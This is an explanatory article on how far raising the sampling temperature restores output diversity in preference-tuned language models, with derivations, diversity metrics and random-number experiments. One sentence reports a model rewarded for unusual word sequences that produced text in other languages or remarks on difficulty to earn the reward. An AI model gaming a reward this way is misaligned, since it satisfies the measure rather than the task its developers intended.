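# How much diversity raising the sampling temperature restores in preference-tuned language models

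## Base models, preference tuning, temperature and measures of diversity

Developers make a chat assistant by training a base model to predict text, then training it further on judgments about which of two answers is better. This second step, called preference tuning, makes the answers more helpful but also more alike. Sixteen stories from a tuned model tend to resemble each other more than sixteen stories from its base model. One way to restore variety without retraining is to raise the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each next word. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, call this kind of adjustment the standard approach. Studies differ on how much variety it restores, partly because they use "diversity" for different measurements.

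### How a model picks the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature. The sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes fresh scores for the next position. Take a vocabulary of only three names, which might follow the words "The doctor was called":

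| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amelia | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| Maria | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| Wei | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At T = 1, the sampler uses the model's trained probabilities unchanged. Any other temperature raises the ratio of two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T, so "Amelia" is 7.4 times as likely as "Wei" at T = 1, 55 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 2.7 times as likely at T = 2. The order of the three tokens never changes. As T approaches 0, the sampler picks the top token every time.

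A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, and at most points in a sentence nearly all of them are wrong. A higher temperature makes those more likely too. If nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token answer has only about a 13% chance of containing none. Any bad token also affects the scores the model computes for later tokens. Coherence collapse is the temperature beyond which most outputs are no longer readable and relevant.

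Truncation sampling guards against this by discarding unlikely tokens before sampling and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's.

Ordinary samplers apply temperature separately at each token. Slocum and colleagues contrast this token-level temperature with sequence-level temperature, which rescales the probabilities of whole answers. No sampler can do that directly, because there are far too many possible answers to list.

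### From base model to preference-tuned model

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues text rather than following requests, so researchers who want a story from it have to start the story themselves. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) prompted their base models with "Once upon a time".

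Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect instructions with example answers, written by people or by other models, and continue training on those answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a much narrower range of text than the web.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to raise the predicted reward of its answers. To keep the model from drifting too far, developers subtract from this reward a KL penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the model's probabilities diverge from those of the SFT model.

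Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. For each preferred answer y and rejected answer y′, training pushes up the quantity

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right)$$

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under the model it started from, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The quantity grows when the new model favours y over y′ more strongly than the old one did. RLHF and DPO both shift the odds between particular answers, whereas temperature flattens every choice alike, so raising it does not run the tuning backwards.

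### Less varied summaries after RLHF

People suspected that RLHF narrows a model's output before anyone had tested this carefully. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues did so in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024; first version October 2023). They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, once with SFT alone and once with SFT followed by RLHF. They then drew 16 summaries at T = 1 for each of 500 posts.

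They then measured two kinds of diversity. Per-input diversity is how much the 16 summaries of one post differ from each other, averaged over the posts. Across-input diversity is how much summaries of different posts differ, using one summary from each post. The RLHF model had far lower per-input diversity than the SFT model, measured both by a count of distinct word sequences and by a distance between text embeddings (explained below). On both measures, the gap in across-input diversity was much smaller. A third measure, which uses a classifier to count contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference.

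Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment on OPT, an older family of base models, in five sizes. These are the scores for the smallest and the largest, where higher means more diverse:

| OPT model and measure | Per input, SFT | Per input, RLHF | Across inputs, SFT | Across inputs, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, distinct sequences | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 125 million parameters, embedding distance | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
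| 6.7 billion parameters, distinct sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, embedding distance | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When the largest RLHF model summarized the same post sixteen times, the summaries were nearly identical. But on these two measures, its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's.

Kirk and colleagues tried four KL penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 with LLaMA and found that heavier penalties went with less diversity and generally worse summaries. One might expect a heavier penalty to preserve diversity, since it holds the model closer to its SFT starting point. They also ran a first trial on general instructions and saw no meaningful differences in diversity. They suspect this is because their measures suit short outputs and RLHF answers are longer.

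The comparison included no untuned base model and used only one temperature. It showed a loss of diversity relative to SFT, but not whether any change to sampling could restore it.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models, from the base model through SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning. On 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers per prompt at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95. Mean embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in two fully tuned versions. The training data affected how much diversity was lost at each stage.

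On creative-writing prompts, one tuned version's lexical diversity (variation in wording) rose while its semantic diversity (variation in content) fell. Its distinct-sequence score, which measures the former, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance, which measures the latter, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Kirk and colleagues had seen both kinds of diversity fall. The two studies compare different pairs of models at different temperatures, so they need not conflict, but neither kind of diversity should be used as a proxy for the other.

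### Four measures and their blind spots

Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. It builds on BLEU, a machine translation score for how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in a reference text. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed scoring each output against all the others and taking the average. Identical outputs score 1 and outputs with nothing in common score 0, so a high Self-BLEU means low diversity. For example, "the dog barked" and "the dog slept" share two of three words and one of two pairs of neighbouring words, so a BLEU that counts both gives √(2/3 × 1/2), or about 0.58. "The doctor rang her father" and "the physician phoned her dad" mean the same thing but share no such pair, so the same BLEU is 0, as it would be for sentences with nothing in common.

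Random tokens score just as well on these measures, which is the more serious fault for anyone studying temperature. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) computes Self-BLEU on the model's tokens instead of words because many high-temperature samples contain tokens that belong to no natural language. The same weakness can also distort training. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a model rewarded for unusual word sequences in its mathematics answers often produced text in another language or remarks about the problem's difficulty.

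Mean embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in content. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The mean distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. Three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 have a mean distance of 0.5.

That average becomes less sensitive as variety increases, as Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score*. If a large set of outputs divides evenly between two unrelated stories, the average distance is about 0.5. With four stories it is 0.75, and with eight it is only 0.875. The average is also unreliable when text is broken. When Slocum and colleagues raised the temperature of a DPO-trained model, embedding distance kept rising up to the edge of the range where responses become almost always nonsensical.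 A language-model judge that rated variety of content gave lower scores to the samples generated at the highest temperatures.

Semantic entropy over labels uses categories instead of geometry. An annotator, usually another language model, assigns each answer a label, and the measure is the entropy of the label frequencies, H = −Σ p log p. If three of four stories are set in a forest and one in a city, the entropy is 0.81 bits. It is 2 bits if all four settings differ and 0 if they are all the same. Springer and colleagues had a language model label each story on eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the narrative structure, and averaged the eight entropies.

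The entropy of the labels misses differences that no label covers. When text is garbled, the entropy also depends on how the annotator handles it. Labeling every unreadable story "none" lowers the entropy, and guessing a different label each time raises it. Readable text can also inflate the entropy. Springer and colleagues note that many of a base model's generations are low in quality or off topic, and an off-topic story can easily add a new label.

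The Vendi score turns similarities into a count. Friedman and Dieng arrange the similarities between n answers in a square table, divide every entry by n, and compute the eigenvalues λ of the result, which sum to 1. The score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

and one can read it as the effective number of different answers. Four answers that form two pairs of twins, with nothing in common between the pairs, score 2. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. Proportions matter as well: 90 copies of one answer and 10 of an unrelated one come to 1.38. For the Olmo models, Karouzos and colleagues report a fall from about 3.4 effective answers in 16 for the base model to about 1.8 after tuning.

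The score reflects only what the chosen similarity function measures. Sixteen nonsense strings with no measured similarity to each other score 16, the maximum for a set of that size. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality.

The other three diversity measures also need to be paired with a measure of quality, but the available quality measures have faults. A common choice is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. *Control the Temperature* (2025) uses high perplexity as a sign of nonsense, but *Before and After Temperature* (2026) cites earlier work in which minimising perplexity led to bland, repetitive text. The same paper warns that language-model judges can overrate an answer that starts well and deteriorates later. Answers sampled at too high a temperature may well fail this way, because their errors accumulate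 as the text goes on.

Validation studies do not settle how well the diversity measures work at high temperature. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) compared measures with GPT-4o's ratings, but only on pairs of text sets of equal quality. This keeps quality from affecting the result, but it also leaves out the comparison that matters most at high temperature, between a fluent set and a garbled one.

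### Three meanings of "restore"

When researchers report that a higher temperature restores diversity, they may mean that the tuned model's outputs vary as much as its base model's. This is a claim about the amount of diversity, and they can test it with any of the four measures.

Raising the temperature can give a tuned model the same amount of diversity as a base model but very different content. Suppose a base model names its fictional doctor Maria in 40% of stories, John in 30%, Wei in 20% and Amelia in 10%, while a tuned model at a higher temperature uses Amelia, Amelie, Amara and Emilia in the same proportions. The entropy of the names is 1.85 bits in both cases, but the tuned model never uses Maria, John or Wei. To restore the base model's distribution, the tuned model would have to give the same answers with the same frequencies.

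Checking that requires the base model's outputs as a reference. Friedman and Dieng distinguish measures that compare a sample with a reference from those that, like their own, use only the sample. Precision and recall both need a reference. Precision measures how much of the output falls within the reference's range, and recall measures how much of that range the output covers. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) uses both to study temperature.

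Someone who needs ten usable story ideas will care more about getting the same amount of variation at equal quality than about either of these. The quality-diversity frontier measures this by showing the best quality a model reaches at each level of diversity as its temperature varies. *Control the Temperature* plots these curves, counts diversity among correct answers only, and summarises each method by the area under its curve.

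Preference tuning may not reduce diversity if only outputs of adequate quality count. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) measures semantic diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold and finds preference-tuned models more diverse than both SFT and base models, although measures that ignore quality often rank them lower. Karouzos and colleagues find that the answer depends on the task. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, about 83% of the drop in diversity remains when only correct answers count. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remains, so most of the lost variety consisted of wrong programs.

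## What temperature can undo in principle

If preference training fully optimized its objective, a short formula would give the tuned model's probability for every possible answer. The same formula can be used to work out which of tuning's effects a higher temperature would reverse. It applies to sequence-level temperature, so it describes only part of what happens in an ordinary sampler.

### The optimum of preference training

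Take a single prompt and let y stand for any complete answer to it. RLHF looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Here r(y) is the reward and π_ref is the reference model, the one that preference tuning starts from. The probabilities have to sum to 1, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

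$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants into a single Z gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a shorter argument that no other model does better than π\*. For any π, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π\*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical.

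The tuned model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At β = 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. Slocum and colleagues note that DPO has the same optimum.

Sampling from this optimum at a sequence-level temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T:

$$\pi^*_T(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta T}\right)$$

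Raising the sampling temperature to T reduces the weight of the reward exactly as training with a penalty T times as heavy would, but it also flattens the reference model. Increasing the penalty makes the optimum approach the reference model, while increasing the temperature makes it approach a uniform distribution over all answers, including those the reference model almost never gives.

The formula describes the optimum of the training objective, which an actual tuned model may not reach. Kirk and colleagues found that heavier penalties were associated with less diversity, which is hard to reconcile with the formula.

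### When raters split 80 to 20

The reward usually comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). If 80% of raters prefer y, the reward gap is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. For two competing answers, Slocum and colleagues put this into the optimum and obtain

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

where p is the share of raters who prefer y. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the raters' odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power.

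Suppose the base model gives both answers equally often and serves as the reference. At β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 among raters become 4¹⁰ to 1 in the tuned model, or about a million to one. These are the splits at different sequence-level temperatures:

| Temperature | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 94.1% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% |
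| 100 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| toward infinity | toward 50% | toward 50% |

The KL penalty does little to prevent the collapse because its weight is small. Moving from an even split to always giving the preferred answer raises both the average reward and the KL divergence by 0.69, but the objective subtracts only a tenth of the divergence.

At T = 10 the model matches the raters, and only in the limit does it match the base model. At β = 0.01, matching the raters would take T = 100. Slocum and colleagues aim for the raters' split. They divide the KL penalty into an entropy term, which rewards variety, and a cross-entropy term, which keeps answers likely under the reference model. With a weight w on entropy and β on cross-entropy, the optimum becomes

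$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/w}\,p^{1/w}$$

Setting w = β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. Raising w above β changes the optimum in the same way as applying a sequence-level temperature of w/β. Setting w = 1 reproduces the raters' odds, except for some remaining influence from the reference model.

Whether 80/20 is the right target depends on why the raters disagree. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they use for their chat experiments, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If the 20% are mistakes, sampling at a temperature of 10 brings back responses that raters chose by mistake.

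Raising the temperature cannot restore the base model's ranking of answers once tuning has reversed it. Suppose the base model gave the preferred answer only 10% of the time, rather than half. Tuning raises its odds to about 117,000 to 1. At T = 10 it still has a 76% share, and no temperature can bring it below 50%. Even a mild preference can reverse the ranking. At β = 0.1, a 60/40 split among raters multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which is enough to put an answer ahead of one that was fifty times as common in the base model.

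### A bias that temperature would cancel

Temperature is the right remedy if tuning sharpened the base model's own preferences without reordering them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that something like this happens because people favour familiar, predictable text. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

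plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out. The true reward is how well the answer does its job, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Answers with the same true reward have the same exponential factor, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref to the power γ, which is the reference model at a temperature of 1/γ. Sampling from the tuned model at a sequence-level temperature of γ exactly undoes this sharpening and restores the relative frequencies these answers had in the reference model.

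When answers differ in quality, the temperature that removes the typicality bias also weakens the preference for good answers. At T = γ, the tuned model becomes π_ref(y) exp(r_true(y)/(α + β)). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, an 80/20 preference based purely on quality multiplies the better answer's odds by about a million at T = 1 and by about 8 at T = γ.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and computed each answer's likelihood under two base models. They then measured how strongly the difference in likelihood predicted which answer got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. They also tested four preference datasets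 with five other base models, and the preferred answer was the more likely one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

This is decent evidence that the bias exists, although equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearer answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, and a preference for its clarity would then appear as bias in the fit.

The estimates are much less useful for choosing a temperature. Used directly with β = 0.1, they give γ = 6.7 and 7.5. But Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, which is the average multiplied by the number of tokens. For answers of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 in the derivation, and γ falls from 6.7 to about 1.06. The same data could therefore imply a drastic change in temperature or hardly any, depending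 on the length of the answers.

The exact inverse also needs several conditions to hold at once:

- Training has reached its optimum.
- The bias is proportional to the log-likelihood of the whole answer.
- The answers in question are equally good.
- The reference model is the base model itself. Usually it is an SFT model, and then the temperature restores the SFT model's frequencies.
- The sampler applies temperature to whole answers.

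Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for several answers with their probabilities, a remedy that does not rely on temperature.

### Order and support

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove what a sequence-level temperature leaves unchanged in general. For any two answers a and b,

$$\log\frac{\pi_T(a)}{\pi_T(b)} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}$$

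Changing the temperature divides the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities by a positive number. This cannot change the logarithm's sign, so the more likely answer stays more likely at every temperature. An answer with zero probability also keeps zero probability, so the set of answers with non-zero probability (the support) stays the same.

Slocum and colleagues consider the fixed order an advantage because the answers that raters like best remain the most likely, but it limits how closely raising the temperature can recover the base model.

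Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity by the chance that two independent draws give the same answer. One divided by that chance is an effective number of answers, similar to the Vendi score. They prove that this number never falls as the sequence-level temperature rises. It ranges from the number of answers tied for most likely to the number with nonzero probability, and each value in between corresponds to some temperature.

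Reaching the right amount does not give the right distribution. In one of their examples, a model and a target distribution assign different probabilities to six outcomes. The target has an effective number of 4.0 and the model only 3.0. Raising the temperature to about 1.5 brings the model to 4.0:

| Outcome | Model, T = 1 | Model, T = 1.5 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 38.6% | 30% |
| B | 25% | 24.3% | 5% |
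| C | 12% | 14.9% | 5% |
| D | 7% | 10.4% | 5% |
| E | 4% | 7.2% | 25% |
| F | 2% | 4.5% | 30% |

The amount of diversity is now right, but F appears in 4.5% of answers instead of 30%, and B is almost five times too common. A higher temperature would bring F closer to one in six, but it could never make F more common than B. Adjusting the temperature can reproduce the target only if the target's probabilities are proportional to some power of the model's probabilities.

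The limit on support matters much less in practice. A softmax assigns every token a probability above zero, so a model that uses one gives some probability to every string up to its maximum length. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge this and make a weaker claim, that if a group of answers has a total probability of ε, the chance that M draws include any of them is at most M × ε. In the 80/20 case at T = 1, the tuned model has about a 0.0015% chance of producing the minority answer in sixteen draws. Truncation sampling makes the limit on support absolute again, because it sets the probability of the discarded tokens to zero.

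The limit on order holds however precise the sampler is and however many samples are drawn, and it matters here because preference tuning easily reorders answers. But it applies only to individual answers, not to groups of them. Suppose one story has a probability of 60% and a hundred others share the remaining 40% equally. At T = 2, the hundred stories' combined probability rises to 89%. If they all name the doctor Maria and the first story uses another name, Maria becomes the most common name. This happens because a hundred different stories use it, regardless of how often the base model did.

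Groups of bad answers gain probability in the same way. Skobelev and colleagues point out that temperature applies the same transformation to valid and invalid answers.

### Temperature on tokens and on whole answers

The sequence-level results do not carry over to ordinary samplers. Both kinds of temperature raise probabilities to the power 1/T, but sequence-level temperature then divides by one constant, the same for every answer. Token-level temperature divides by a new constant at each step:

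$$\pi_T^{\mathrm{token}}(y) = \prod_i \frac{\pi(y_i \mid y_{<i})^{1/T}}{Z(y_{<i})}$$

The constant Z(y_<i) depends on the text so far. Above T = 1, it is larger at steps where the model has many plausible ways to continue. Compared with sequence-level temperature, token-level temperature therefore shifts probability away from answers that include such steps.

Raising the token-level temperature can even reduce diversity. In an example by Skobelev and colleagues, a model has a 40% chance of stopping immediately, which counts as one answer. Otherwise it continues with one of 100 equally likely endings. At T = 1, the effective number of answers is 6.1. A token-level temperature of 2 moves the first choice closer to an even split, which makes stopping more common, but the 100 endings were already equally likely and stay that way. The effective number therefore falls to 4.9. A sequence-level temperature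 of 2 would raise it to about 70, because it evens out the probabilities of all 101 complete answers.

This can happen in real models. Skobelev and colleagues cite measurements by Arnold and colleagues (2024) in which raising the token-level temperature sometimes made the sampled texts more probable, on average, under the original model. Raising the sequence-level temperature makes them less probable on average.

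Token-level temperature can also change how answers rank by probability. For example, one opening might have a probability of 92% and ten equally likely endings, while another has 8% and a single ending. At T = 1, each of the first opening's ten answers has a probability of 9.2%, and the second opening's only answer has 8%. At T = 2, the second opening's answer rises to 22.8%, and each of the ten falls to 7.7%. This change in ranking depends on how the endings branch and has no connection to the ranking in the base model.

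Token-level temperatures cannot always reproduce the effect of a sequence-level temperature, even when they are set separately at each step. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) gives an example in which two outcomes are equally likely under any choice of token-level temperatures but have probabilities of 57.6% and 42.4% under a sequence-level temperature of 0.5.

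Samplers use token-level temperature because it adds only one pass over the vocabulary per token, as *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) notes. They would have to approximate sequence-level temperature. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes how to sample from distributions over whole texts with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm draws a complete text from a distribution that is easier to sample from, compares it with the previous text, and either accepts the new one or repeats the old one. Over many draws, the frequencies of the texts approach those of the desired distribution.

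Being faithful to the whole-text distribution does not guarantee better text. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) used this algorithm to compare whole-text versions of top-k and top-p with the usual token-by-token versions. On Pythia, a family of open base models, the whole-text versions did worse in most settings. The experiment tested truncation and not temperature directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a whole-text method must be better.

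### Why long texts break suddenly

Tokens that make no sense gain the most from a higher temperature, because they start with the lowest probabilities. Consider an invented model writing a story. At some point it has two good next tokens, "said" with a probability of 0.9 and "whispered" with 0.099. Another 50,000 tokens would be nonsense here, and together they have a probability of 0.001. Suppose that every step of a 200-token answer looks like this one:

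| T | "said" | "whispered" | All bad tokens | Chance of 200 tokens with no bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 82% |
| 1.1 | 87.7% | 11.8% | 0.5% | 38% |
| 1.2 | 84.8% | 13.5% | 1.8% | 3% |
| 1.3 | 80.1% | 14.7% | 5.2% | 0.002% |
| 1.5 | 61.5% | 14.1% | 24.3% | practically zero |
| 2 | 11.4% | 3.8% | 84.8% | practically zero |

Raising T from 1 to 1.2 multiplies the odds of "whispered" against "said" by 1.4, and the odds of any single bad token against "said" by 19. Each bad token is still extremely unlikely, but there are 50,000 of them.

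Useful variety barely grows. The share of "whispered" peaks at around 15% near T = 1.4 and then falls, because the bad tokens take probability from both good tokens. By that point, almost no 200-token answer is free of errors.

If each step has a probability b of producing a bad token, the probability that an answer of n tokens is clean, meaning it has no bad tokens, is (1 − b)ⁿ. Long answers therefore break down suddenly as the temperature rises. At T = 1.2, 91% of five-token answers are clean, but only 70% of 20-token answers and 3% of 200-token answers are. The clean share falls to about half at T = 1.25 for 20-token answers and at about T = 1.07 for 200-token answers, so a temperature that suits a one-word answer can ruin a story by the same model.

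The exact temperatures depend on the invented numbers. In a real model, the tail is uneven and the probabilities change from step to step. One bad token may not make an answer unreadable, so coherence may collapse at a higher temperature than the last column suggests. But the calculation leaves out the damage a bad token does to later predictions, which would lower that temperature.

Truncation would help in this example. With a min-p threshold of 0.1, the sampler discards all 50,000 bad tokens and keeps both good ones. The probability of "whispered" then rises to 18.7% at T = 1.5 and 24.9% at T = 2. Real tails also contain rare but sensible words, and truncation discards those too.

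Sequence-level temperature does not automatically prevent incoherence. In the invented model, the probabilities at each step do not depend on earlier tokens, so for answers of a fixed length, sequence-level and token-level temperature give identical results, and the text becomes incoherent at the same temperature. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* describes sequence-level temperature as tending to preserve coherence, but keeping strings in the same order of probability does not guarantee it. Nonsense strings can be so numerous that they make up most of the samples, even if each one is less likely than every good answer.

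Slocum and colleagues report that models trained with their separate entropy term never produced mostly nonsense, even at very high sequence-level temperatures. This may be because their DPO-style loss compares only pairs of answers from the preference data, so it does not directly require the model to make random strings more likely. Raising the temperature at sampling time, however, increases the odds of every unlikely string relative to the likely ones.

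## Random numbers, word-colour associations and other short answers

Asking for a random number is about the easiest test of a high temperature. If the answer is a single token, there is no later text for it to disrupt. Token-level and sequence-level temperature also have the same effect on a one-token answer, so the fixed ranking of answers described in the previous section holds exactly. That limit hardly matters here, because every number should be equally likely and a higher temperature moves all the valid answers towards equal probability whatever their initial ranking.

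### A GPT-3 model that favoured 97

In 2022, a researcher at Conjecture, an AI safety company, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 base model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. At T = 1, text-davinci-002 answered the question "Are bugs real?" in nearly the same words each time, saying that there is no single answer. It often gave the tokens of this reply probabilities above 99%. The base model's replies varied far more. A reader who repeated the test with only the question as the prompt found a weaker effect, with about 36% of replies opening by saying there is no simple answer and 38% opening with "Yes".

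When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Rewording the request sometimes changed the favourite, whose probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%. The two models' rankings of the numbers appeared to be unrelated.

The researcher expected that raising the temperature would not restore diversity. Temperature is a very simple transformation, so it could undo the effects of tuning only if they were equally simple, which seemed unlikely given the reshuffled rankings. On the question about bugs, T = 1.4 made little difference. At T = 1.9 the replies soon became incoherent, but they followed the usual formula up to the first nonsensical token. This was an informal test on whole-sentence replies, so it is weak evidence about one-token answers.

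### Which stage of training is responsible

The researcher first blamed RLHF but later corrected this. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7, apparently without any reinforcement learning. The base model was probably code-davinci-002, not davinci, although the two gave similar random numbers.

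Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, to the comparison. That model did not settle on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than the two tuned models'. Conjecture saw no strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from other fine-tuning, and argued that the KL penalty should keep an RLHF model's entropy close to that of the model it started from.

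Two of the four prompts were poor tests because they imitated a Python session and a command line, and the earlier comparison had already found that text-davinci-002 gives fairly even random numbers when it simulates Python. The argument from the KL penalty is also hard to reconcile with Kirk and colleagues' finding that heavier penalties went with less diversity. Readers objected that next-token entropy misses sameness that only shows over a whole text. This objection is fair for stories but doesn't apply to one-token answers, where next-token entropy covers the whole answer.

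Newer evidence supports about half of Conjecture's conclusion. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to draw from a distribution stated in the prompt, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 choice. They made 200 calls for each of five targets and measured the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move for the answers to match the target. These are the averages:

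| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

According to its public description, the tuned Mistral model had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so a model can lose diversity without RLHF. But preference tuning seems to add to the loss that SFT begins. In OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on code did not cause a similar loss in Qwen2.5, where the distance was 0.17.

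The base models were not good samplers either. All three missed both of the five-way targets by more than 0.20. On one target, a 70/30 choice, the tuned Llama model did better than its base, with a distance of 0.02 against the base's 0.15.

### Exact probabilities for fifteen pairs of models

Sampling 200 times gives only a rough estimate of a model's probability distribution over many numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated each integer's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model stops after them. Without the stopping probability, the probability of 1 would include every answer that starts with a 1.

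The prompt asked for a random integer from 1 to 30. Tuned models continued from the word "Answer:", and base models continued a pattern of two worked examples, so that both had to produce a number at the same point. At T = 1, all 15 tuned models were further from an even spread than their base models. Six of the pairs show the range, on a scale where the maximum is 0.967:

| Model | Distance from even, base | Distance from even, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
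|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

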